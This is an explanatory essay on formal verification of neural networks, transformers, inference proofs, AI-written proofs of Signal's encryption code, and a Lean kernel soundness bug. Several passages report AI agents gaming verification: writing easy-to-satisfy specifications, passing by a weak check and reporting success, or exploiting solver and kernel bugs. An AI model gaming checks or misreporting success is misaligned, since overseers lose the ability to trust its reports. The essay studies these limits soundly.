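The proof assumes that the time between doses is at least as long as the time to this peak, so the drug from all earlier doses is already declining whenever the device gives a new one. The network therefore only has to choose a dose whose own peak, added to the current concentration, stays within the limit. By induction, the concentration never exceeds the limit, no matter how many doses the device gives.

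The peak involves exponentials, which Marabou cannot handle. The specification replaces them with rational upper and lower bounds, much as the bound |tanh x| ≤ |x| removed tanh from the earlier example. Rocq proves these bounds correct. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units, and the team trained it to satisfy the specification.

The Rocq proof holds for any positive absorption and elimination rates that differ from each other. Marabou verifies the network for only one set of values at a time, so a patient with different rates would need a new check. The equation also treats the body as a single container of blood, so the theorem doesn't cover patients who absorb or eliminate the drug in a more complicated way.

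## Transformers: proofs about a trained model and about a single run

Language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Each layer uses attention, which computes a weighted average of information from other positions for every position in the sequence. The network then gives each possible next token a score. To write a reply, a program picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

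If a model's numbers have a fixed number of bits and its prompts and replies have a maximum length, every precisely specified property of its replies is decidable, because a program can try every prompt and check every possible reply. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. ReLU verifiers handle infinitely many inputs by treating whole regions at once, and a usable proof about a language model would also have to cover huge numbers of prompts together.

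### Which questions about transformers are decidable

Without these limits, the question can become undecidable. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) cite earlier proofs that idealised transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can simulate any Turing machine. Such a transformer can write any number of tokens and read them back, so its output can serve as the machine's tape. A program that could always determine whether such a transformer will ever write a certain token would solve the halting problem.

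Sälzer and colleagues studied a simpler type, the encoder, which reads its input once, outputs a number and stops. They asked whether some input makes a given encoder output 1. If 1 means a bad output, the encoder is safe when no such input exists. Running the encoder shows what it outputs for one input, but there are infinitely many inputs if their length has no limit.

| Encoders | Length of input | Does any input give the output 1? |
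|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | unlimited | undecidable |
| Precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length | unlimited | undecidable |
| Any encoder that a program can run | at most n | decidable |
| Fixed number of bits | unlimited | decidable |

The first two results come from a tiling problem, in which square tiles must match their neighbours. The input lists the tiles of a pattern, and the encoder uses attention to compare each tile with its neighbours. It outputs 1 if the whole pattern is correct. No program can decide for every set of tiles whether a correct pattern of the required kind exists, so no program can decide the question about encoders either. As with Turing machines, a program can list the unsafe encoders but not the safe ones.

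An encoder that works with a fixed number of bits can tell only finitely many positions apart, so its position codes must eventually repeat. Sälzer and colleagues show that this has much the same effect as limiting the length of the input.

The decidable problems for these encoders are still hard. With at most n tokens, the problem is NP-complete if n is written in unary, as a row of n marks. If n is written in binary, where ten digits are enough for 1,000, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, a class like NP but with exponentially long evidence and checking time. The fixed-bit problem is at least as hard as anything in NEXPTIME. These last two problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas the problem for ReLU networks would have one if P = NP.

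Someone could still prove one trained model safe, or build an incomplete verifier. All the transformer verifiers that Sälzer and colleagues cite are incomplete.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove properties of trained transformers without checking every input. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm it has learned. They reasoned that someone who knows the algorithm can write a shorter proof.

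The experiment used 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random start to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention mechanism and about 8,300 parameters. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to try them all, and the models answer 99.92% correctly on average.

Each proof gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy. It consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any model of this design, the number is never higher than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations the program performs.

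All the models learned roughly the same algorithm. Attention gives each number a weight, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 5, 20, 12, 23, then 23 gets about 98% of the attention. The model copies whatever it attends to into its output, so 23 gets the highest score. The last number in the input also affects the output without passing through attention, but only slightly.

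The simplest proof runs the model on every input. The next one uses the fact that attention takes averages. If a model is right on (23, 5, 5, 8), (23, 12, 12, 8) and a few similar inputs, it must also be right on (23, 5, 12, 8). So the program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also computes parts of the model once and reuses them. Together these two shortcuts cut the work by a factor of about four million.

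Shorter proofs use only two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the rest. Some also replace part of the model with a simpler approximation and allow for the largest error this could cause.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
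| The same, without the regrouping described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Two at a time, with a simplified direct effect of the last number | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a standard bound on the error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof leaves about 787,000 inputs unproved for an average model, although the model gets only about 13,000 wrong. The last proof covers about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

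For such a small vocabulary, going from three numbers to two saves little work and loses a lot of accuracy. The saving would matter more with a larger vocabulary, because the work in the second proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, while the work in the shorter proofs grows with its square. For 50,000 tokens, the cube is 50,000 times the square.

Regrouping doubles the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with almost no extra work. Suppose we want the smallest possible value of f + g, where both depend on a number y, and g also varies by up to 1 either way for other reasons:

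| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 10 |
| g | 10 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 |

The true minimum of f + g is 9. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 + (−1) = −1, which is too low because f is smallest at y = 0 and g is smallest at y = 1. If we first move the average of g for each y into f, then f is 10 for both values of y and g is only ±1, so minimising separately gives 10 − 1 = 9. Gross and colleagues knew where to do this because they knew which parts of the model hardly vary.

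### Errors without structure

The approximations in these proofs are usually very good. In the table of attention scores, for example, one simple pattern ("larger numbers get more attention") is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The rest looks like random noise and hardly affects the model's answers, but a proof still has to account for it.

Suppose a calculation adds up 10,000 errors, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1, but if they all have the same sign, the total is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows that the signs can't all agree. Adding up the actual errors would avoid this, but the proof would no longer be short.

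The problem gets worse when errors pass from one step to the next. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. Gross and colleagues tried to simplify each matrix separately, which would have avoided multiplying them out. But the resulting worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof gave only a trivial bound. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If so, a large transformer could be very accurate and well understood, yet have no short proof of its accuracy.

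They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of how errors typically behave. That might give useful numbers for larger models, but the result would no longer be a proof. This matters for safety because an attacker can look for the inputs on which the errors add up.

Their models with more faithful approximations got better bounds from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network. A good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound. Proofs can serve this purpose even when their bounds are too low for anyone to rely on the model.

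### BlockCert and billion-parameter models

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with much larger transformers. The method treats a model as a stack of blocks, makes a replacement for each block and issues a certificate recording how closely the replacement matches the original. Andric applied it to all 22 blocks of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and to three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion.

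These certificates are records of tests. They list the errors on a particular set of prompts and cryptographic fingerprints of the files, so anyone can repeat the test and get the same numbers. The main test set for TinyLlama has ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. The replacements also use the original weights, so they have only small numerical differences from the original blocks. As expected, the rebuilt TinyLlama predicts text almost exactly as well as the original.

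BlockCert does include a real proof, which Andric checked in Lean. Suppose that block i's replacement is never off by more than εᵢ, and that no later block j can enlarge a difference in its input by more than a factor Lⱼ. With blocks numbered from 0 to n − 1, the final outputs then differ by at most

Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · Lₙ₋₁.

The theorem holds for all inputs if its assumptions do, but Andric measured the errors εᵢ only on the test prompts. The factors also make the theorem's bound very loose. For the five TinyLlama blocks that Andric lists, the upper bounds on L lie between 160,000 and 600,000. If the other blocks are similar, the theorem multiplies the first block's error of 0.002 by more than 10¹⁰⁰. The largest difference that Andric observed anywhere in the model was about 2.13.

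So worst-case errors build up in TinyLlama as they did in the models with 8,300 parameters, but over 22 blocks instead of one. BlockCert shows that tools for recording and repeating tests work at a billion parameters, but it doesn't extend proofs about all inputs to that size.

### Proving what happened in one run

Proving that a model gave a particular reply to a particular prompt is a different task. A finished run is a finite calculation, so the proof needs no invariant or open-ended search. It is hard to make checking the proof take much less computation than repeating the run, without revealing the model's weights.

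Anthropic released a system for this, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. It built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A customer could use the system to check that a provider hasn't substituted a cheaper model, and an evaluator could check that the model it tested is the one the public gets.

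FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof, which doesn't list every step. A standard example shows how a few random checks can replace a long calculation. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Multiplying them in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, we can pick a random list of numbers r, after C is fixed, and check whether

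A(Br) = Cr.

This takes three million multiplications. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, which is negligible when p is close to 2⁶⁴.

A system like FlashProve uses the same principle for a whole run:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. It runs the model and records the intermediate values.
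3. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, so that changing a single value changes a large share of the encoded record, and commits to the result.
4. A hash of the commitments determines which random checks to make. The provider can't know the checks before it has fixed the record.
5. The verifier makes the checks and accepts the reply if all of them succeed.

These proofs are sound only under assumptions about cryptography, and even then a false claim has a tiny chance of passing. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, calculates this chance as 2⁻¹⁰³ for a similar system.

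The proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve replaces the usual floating-point model with a version that uses only integers, with tables for the functions that aren't simple sums and products. The main test used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Help Net Security gives these figures for a request of 1,024 tokens:

| | FlashProve |
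|---|---|
| Size of proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking time, 24 processor threads | about 17 seconds |
| Checking time, one thread | about 21 seconds |
| Proving speed on one H100 graphics processor | about 110 tokens per second |
| Preparing the commitment | about 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Size of commitment | 6.5 MB |

Proving took about 72 times as much processor time as an ordinary run in a fast serving system, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The overhead is large but predictable. Nobody can give a comparable figure for proving that Llama 4 Maverick never produces a certain kind of reply.

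### What a FlashProve proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token. Solberg explains that it shows which token the integer model scores highest after the text in the window. Another setting checks every token of a stored reply but accepts tokens that didn't score highest, within limits the user chooses. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, points out that this looser check doesn't establish how the text was produced.

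The integer model also differs slightly from the one companies normally serve. In two sets of text, its first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If such differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's first choice at every position. A provider that wants exact proofs would therefore have to serve the integer model.

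Solberg's own system, Sable, covers whole replies, including random token choices and where the reply stops. It takes 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B. The proof is larger, at about 135 MiB, and doesn't hide the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Its integer version of the model ranks the same token highest as the original does at 86.3% of positions.

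*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a separate project despite its name, keeps the floating-point model and checks randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, allowing for rounding. If at least half of the calculation is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss the errors is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. But with the default settings, a provider could get just under half of it wrong on every reply and still pass. Song's largest complete test at a realistic number of checks used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

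FlashProve's trusted base is easier to examine than most. The team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only what the theorem covers. The fast C++ verifier gave the same result on every test proof, though nobody has proved that it always will. Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly. The customer also has to get the model's commitment from someone trustworthy, because a dishonest provider could publish the commitment of a cheaper model under the name of a better one.

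Even if all of this is right, the proof shows only where an answer came from. The provider can prove that the model wrote false medical advice or working malware just as easily as that it wrote a correct answer. A proof of origin would help with safety if someone also had a proof that the same integer version of the model is safe, because it would show that the safe model was the one running.

A proof can also show that a single answer is correct. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* proposes training models to prove each answer to a verification program. Suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, along with the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. A program can check the equation and confirm that 6 divides both numbers. The equation implies that any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides 6, so none is larger than 6. The user doesn't need to know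 which model gave the answer or how reliable it usually is. But this works only because "greatest common divisor" has an exact definition.

### Harmful output has no agreed formal definition

The theorems about transformers concern properties that a program can test. Sälzer and colleagues give the example that a certain key must always be followed by a permitted value. Gross and colleagues' method works with any formally specified measure of performance, and the specification for finding the largest of four numbers is one line long. People want language models to be honest, to do what users mean and not to help anyone cause serious harm, but none of these properties has a generally accepted formal specification.

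Lists of forbidden words are precise but don't capture what people mean. Andric tested whether a small change to TinyLlama would make it refuse harmful requests. To count as a refusal, a reply had to contain a phrase such as "I'm sorry" and none of the words treated as signs of harm, such as "ransomware". By this rule, "I'm sorry, I can't help you write ransomware" is a failure. The best setting that left harmless answers intact raised the number of correct refusals from 0 to 3 out of 12, but it's hard to say what that means for safety.

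A list of forbidden texts, however long, would have a different problem. If a model can translate or correct any text, a user can make it output any text by including that text in the prompt. Whether a reply is harmful depends on the prompt, what the user already knows and what they do next. For example, a warning not to mix bleach with ammonia contains the same facts as instructions for making a poisonous gas.

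One could train a second network to recognise harmful replies and define "harmful" as whatever it flags. The statement "this model never writes a reply that the second network flags" is exact, and for a bounded model it is decidable in principle. But a proof of it would not rule out harmful replies that the second network misses. The second network also has no formal specification, only examples that people have labelled.

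Formal rules are easier to write for actions than for text. A company could require that an AI agent never make a payment of more than $100 without a person's approval, and enforce this with an ordinary program between the agent and the bank that blocks any payment that breaks the rule. Engineers would need to verify only that program, not the transformer. The agent could still persuade someone to approve a payment they shouldn't.

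## Signal's encryption code: proofs written by AI agents

A program that blocks unapproved payments is ordinary software, and people can state exactly what it must do. But proofs about ordinary software used to take so much work that few programs had them. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, took six years, according to *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Tom's Hardware). In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app in only four weeks. Its system, AlphaProof Code, uses Gemini models to write proofs in Lean. The proofs cover Signal's core protections down to individual machine instructions, according to *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026).

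### What the agents proved

The proofs are about libsignal, Signal's encryption library. The team linked it to a small command-line program and compiled the result for a 64-bit ARM processor. The proofs cover how two people set up a conversation and exchange messages, but not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports ten theorems.

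Some of these theorems concern stolen keys. In a simplified version of Signal's method, each message has its own key, and the phone computes each key from the last:

k₁ = H(k₀), k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), …

The function H is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The phone deletes each key after use, so someone who steals k₅ can't work back to k₄ and read older messages. This is called forward secrecy. The thief can still compute k₆ and every later key, so the two phones regularly mix in fresh secrets. After that, the stolen key is useless for new messages, which is called post-compromise security. This protection doesn't help if the thief still has access to the phone, as Libnanews' *Signal* points out.

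### From processor instructions to a security theorem

The work had five stages:

1. The team chose what to verify and wrote instructions for the agents.
2. Agents defined in Lean how the processor's instructions, registers and memory work, and how Linux runs a program.
3. People and AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol itself.
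4. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled program does what the specifications require.
5. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of it for people to check.

The model of the processor is a function from one machine state to the next. A state gives the contents of 31 general registers, the memory and the address of the next instruction. For example, the instruction "add x0, x1, x2" replaces x0 with (x1 + x2) mod 2⁶⁴ and moves on to the next address. Applying such definitions in order shows what a stretch of code does, and each loop needs an invariant.

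Most proofs about encryption protocols cover only the design, so they can't rule out mistakes in the code. Because the agents reasoned about the compiled program, their proof covers the code and doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The proof applies only to that program, but according to VPNLab, the team expects the results to hold for the phone apps if the apps run the protocol code unchanged.

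In a comment on Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, Clive Robinson asks who will read six million lines of Lean. Nobody has to, because Lean's kernel checks them, though the kernel could have a bug, which is a separate problem. People do have to get the trusted base right. It includes about 26,000 lines (two to three paperbacks, by Robinson's estimate of 10,000 lines each) containing the security specifications and the model of the processor.

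### What the proof assumes about cryptography

The theorems don't say that breaking Signal's encryption is impossible. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key. The main proofs instead show that anyone who broke the protocol in a realistic time could also break one of its components. Results of this kind usually have the form

ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ,

where ε is the attacker's chance of breaking the protocol and each εᵢ is the chance of breaking component i with similar effort. If all the components are strong, so is the protocol.

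Nobody has proved that the components are strong. A proof would have to show that no fast program can break them, including programs nobody has thought of. A general proof of this kind would also show that P ≠ NP. Cryptographers trust the components because many people have tried and failed to break them.

These proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. EconoTimes reports a separate proof that the secret agreed at the start of a conversation stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer. That proof is symbolic, meaning it treats encryption as a box that opens only with the right key. An attack is then a finite list of moves that ends in a bad state, where the attacker knows the secret, so "the attacker never learns the secret" is a safety property in the usual sense.

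Libnanews adds that the proofs rely on contracts that specify what each low-level cryptographic routine does, without examining the routine's code. Other projects have verified such code. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library used in Signal. It worked from contracts it was given and a trusted library of facts about arithmetic. Combining the two results would require showing that the contracts match and that the compiled code does what the verified source code does.

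The Signal proofs also leave out group chats, the phone apps, use on several devices, key generation, and leaks through timing or power consumption. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read the messages, even though every theorem in the project would still be true.

Earlier work fills part of the timing gap. In *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, describes a verified implementation of ML-KEM, a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. Cryspen proved the code's correctness and its secret independence, which roughly means that secret values don't affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the code uses. This rules out some timing leaks in the ML-KEM code, but not in the rest of Signal.

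### Two old bugs put back

To test the system, the team reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago, each in a separate copy of the program. For each copy, AlphaProof Code proved that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems, and Lean checked the proof.

That is stronger than failing to verify the program. Schneier quotes a *Wired* report saying that the system identified the old flaws and showed that the protocol "could not be formally verified". The quoted phrase would also fit a failed search for a proof of security, which wouldn't show that the program was insecure.

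The test was also a partial check on the specifications. If the team had accidentally written a security theorem that every program satisfied, the buggy programs would have satisfied it too. They didn't, so at least those parts of the specification rule out some faulty programs. But two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew about both in advance.

A program can search for a proof that the software is safe and, at the same time, for a proof that it is unsafe. If the software is unsafe, one of the searches must end. If it is safe but the theory has no proof of its safety, both may run forever.

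### Blind search and guided search

The program that lists every theorem would eventually find any of these proofs. A text of 1,000 characters is only a few dozen lines of Lean, but with an alphabet of 100 symbols there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ such texts. Checking them all at 10¹⁸ texts a second would take 10¹⁹⁸² seconds.

A language model makes some texts much more likely than others. Suppose a proof has 300 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. The chance of writing the whole proof in one try is 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. At 0.99 per token, the chance is about 5%, so it would take about 20 tries on average. A statement usually has many correct proofs, which improves the odds further.

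Breaking a proof into lemmas helps even more. If a proof needs ten lemmas and the model has a 1% chance of proving each, it will prove all ten together in about one of every 10²⁰ attempts. Checking each lemma separately and keeping the ones that work reduces this to about 100 attempts per lemma, or 1,000 in all. A checker makes this possible by identifying exactly which steps failed.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code written in Rust, using 125,000 lines of Lean. More than half of those lines belong to theorems with proofs shorter than 100 lines. Only 14 proofs are longer than 500 lines, and the longest is about 1,100.

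*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) calls the model in such a system a "statistical proposer" and the checker a "deductive verifier". As with proof-carrying code, it doesn't matter how the proposer works. In the title, Π₁ refers to statements that every number passes a given mechanical test, such as "after t steps, the program is not in a bad state". Σ₁ refers to statements that at least one number passes a given test, such as "text number n is a correct proof".

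The exhaustive search finds a proof whenever one exists, but a search guided by a language model may not. Software that runs language models often discards unlikely tokens, and every model has a limit on how much text it can handle. A proof that needs a discarded token or exceeds the limit will never appear, however many times the model tries. A model that could write texts of any length, and gave every text some chance of being written, would be doing an exhaustive search in random order, and would find an existing proof with probability 1 if it ran forever.

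The simple way to get the guarantee back is to run both searches, giving each half the time. The exhaustive search will eventually find a proof if one exists, even if the model never would, and a proof that the model alone would find in an hour takes at most two hours.

Leonid Levin extended this idea in 1973 to every possible search program at once. A program of length L bits gets a share 2⁻ᴸ of the computing time, so shorter programs run more often. (The programs must be written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than 1.) The schedule works in rounds:

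- In round k, run each program of length L ≤ k from the start for 2ᵏ⁻ᴸ steps.
- Check anything it outputs, and stop if it is a correct proof.
- Otherwise go on to round k + 1.

Round k runs programs for at most 2ᵏ steps in total. Suppose some program of length L outputs a proof after T steps. The program finishes by the first round in which 2ᵏ⁻ᴸ is at least T, and the rounds up to and including that one take fewer than 4 · 2ᴸ · T steps in total. Apart from the time for checking, Levin's search is therefore slower than the best program by at most a constant factor.

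The constant 2ᴸ is about 10³⁰ for a search program of only 100 bits, and a language model has billions of bits. The exhaustive half of a combined search would be just as useless in practice, so an engineer might sensibly leave it out, even though that means losing the guarantee it provides.

### How often AI provers succeed

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* reports that the company's own system, Aleph, proved 94% of a set of 100 verification tasks from real software. Harmonic's Aristotle proved 69% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 65%. On Verina, another verification benchmark, Aleph scored 100% and Aristotle 96.8%. Models have improved since then, and AlphaProof Code already runs on Gemini 4.

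Success rates are lower when nobody knows whether a proof exists. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, another DeepMind system settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Some of the unproved conjectures may be false, and others may have proofs the system missed.

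Software is an easier case, because programmers usually have a reason to believe their code works, and a prover can often follow that reason. Proving software correct is also getting cheap. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* estimates the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, though this varies a lot between algorithms and models. Once CryptoProver had the contracts, it needed only hours to verify a whole library. DeepMind hasn't published what the Signal project cost. In The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*, Chaudhuri says there is "a long distance to go" before the method covers all the world's software.

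DeepMind also had a head start. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that the Signal Foundation had already done some formal verification. Four weeks may therefore be a poor guide to how long the agents would need for software that nobody had specified or studied.

### Specifications that miss the point

The DeepMind team spent most of its effort on specifications rather than proofs. Tom's Hardware quotes the team's main lesson: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

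Suppose a programmer's specification for a sorting program is "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. This mistake is easy to see, but a specification with thousands of lines can contain many like it that are hard to spot. A precondition that no input meets is even worse, because every program satisfies the specification and the proof is trivial.

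*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes mistakes of this kind in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One program derived cryptographic keys in the wrong order and still passed every check. This could happen if the specification required only that the program derive two 32-byte keys from a shared secret, one for sending and one for receiving, since a program that swapped them would still meet it. Another program encoded data correctly for only one of the parameter settings it was meant to support. In a third case, the agent got around a weak check and reported success.

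A correct specification may also cover too little. lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, has a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. In 2026 a tester fed it large numbers of malformed files and found two bugs, both outside what the proof covered. One was in the archive-reading code, which had no proof. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The theorem was true, but it concerned files that the library itself compressed, and an attacker can send any file.

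Similarly, a proof can cover only one of several versions of the code. CryptoProver also verified an implementation of the cipher ChaCha20, but only the portable version. The proof does not cover the library's faster versions, which are for processors with special instructions that handle several numbers at once.

Announcements can make these limits unclear. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the verification had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

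### Should AI write the specifications?

Most software has no formal specification, and there are far too few experts to write them all. Don Syme's Lean Squad goes furthest in leaving this work to AI. Its agents study a codebase, decide what the code should do, write the specifications and prove theorems, with almost no human work. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports more than 1,200 theorems about three real projects, and bugs found in a drone autopilot.

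The best argument for this approach is that it can find bugs. If the code violates a specification written by an agent, a person can look at the violation and judge whether it matters, so a bad specification wastes a few minutes. But if the code satisfies the specification, nothing prompts anyone to look for what the specification left out.

Chaudhuri objects to AI writing both the goals and the proofs. In Xataka's account of his *Wired* interview, he compares this to sitting an exam you wrote yourself. An agent under pressure to succeed may choose a specification because it is easy to satisfy. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) likewise warns that AI agents can "just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software".

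*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* shows how to remove another weak point. Verus, the tool that CryptoProver uses for Rust, relies on a program called z3 to check logical formulas, so a bug in z3 could cause Verus to accept a false claim. Agents built verified checkers for the certificates that such solvers produce, and with these Verus no longer had to trust z3 for the code tested. This prevents an agent from passing by exploiting a bug in the solver, but the agent could still pass with a weak specification, because the checkers don't assess the specification.

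Human review works, but it takes time. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that verification took one to two times as long as writing the original paper, whereas ten times is common. Most of that time went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. A mathematical theorem may take a few lines to state, but reviewing a full cryptographic protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean.

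DeepMind's compromise, in which AI models help draft the specifications and experts review all of them, seems about right for code that millions of people depend on. Reviewers can also test a specification before trusting it, by checking that it rejects programs with known bugs, trying it on examples, and using a prover to derive consequences that ought to follow. These tests don't show that the specification is complete, but each can expose a mistake that reviewers might miss by reading alone.

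### Software around a learned model

A proof about Signal's code doesn't need a theory of how attackers think. It allows an attacker to send any messages at all, within the stated limits on computing power, and shows that the protections hold regardless. Software that controls an AI agent can have a proof of the same kind. For the program that guards a bank account, the claim would be:

For every sequence of requests, the program never sends the bank a payment above $100 without a matching approval.

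"Every sequence" includes whatever a language model might write, so the proof holds whether the model's output is helpful, mistaken or an attempt to steal the money, and it would still hold if the model were replaced. AlphaProof Code's approach should suit programs like this, which are much smaller than libsignal. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* proposes similar work on access-control policies, the rules for who or what may use which parts of a computer system.

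Such a proof covers only what passes through the program. If the agent can reach the bank another way or change the list of approvals, it may still send the money even though the theorem is true. Engineers would have to include those routes in the model of the system, just as the Signal team would have to add key generation to its model to cover predictable keys.

Agents could also prove that the software running a neural network carries out the intended calculation, which would rule out programming errors but not dangerous advice. Specifications took most of the Signal team's effort, even though it had a published protocol and well-studied definitions of secrecy. The rule "never help anyone cause serious harm" has no agreed formal definition, so the agents would have no theorem to prove.

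## The false Collatz proof that Lean accepted

Anyone who relies on the Signal proofs relies on Lean's kernel to reject any wrong step. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which the kernel accepted even though it was wrong.

The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule for whole numbers: halve an even number, and multiply an odd number by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, repeating the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number above 0 eventually leads to 1. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Kumar's file didn't either, but it contained no "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. It also passed nanoda, a separate Lean proof checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

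On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False, a statement that has no proof if Lean's logic is consistent. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report and released a corrected version the same day. skybrian quotes much of their account of what went wrong in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to help launch his company, which uses Candle, a checker that has itself been proved correct.

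### Two unrelated bugs

In Lean every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of whole numbers". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The kernel checks a proof by confirming that each expression in it has the right type. If the kernel gets a type wrong, it can therefore accept a proof of a false statement.

Users can define types that refer to themselves through another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. For such a definition, the kernel generates a helper type and checks that type. If the outer type (the list, in this example) had a parameter that its data didn't use, the helper type omitted the parameter, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. An expression that made no sense in that position could then lead to a proof of False.

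Ordinary Lean source code couldn't trigger the bug, because the program that translates source code for the kernel does check those expressions. But a Lean file can also contain programs that send definitions directly to the kernel. Lean's logic forbids the bad definition, so the mistake was in the kernel's code.

Nanoda did check the expression that the kernel skipped, but wrongly accepted it because of a bug of its own. When an expression picked out one component of a structured value, nanoda didn't check the name of the value's type. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so only an out-of-date nanoda accepted Kumar's file. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

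### One proof of False proves everything

A contradiction implies every statement. If A is a theorem, then so is "A or B", for any B. If "not A" is also a theorem, B follows. Lean has a rule that turns a proof of False directly into a proof of anything. Anyone who could exploit the bug could therefore add a few lines and "prove" that an unsafe program never enters a bad state.

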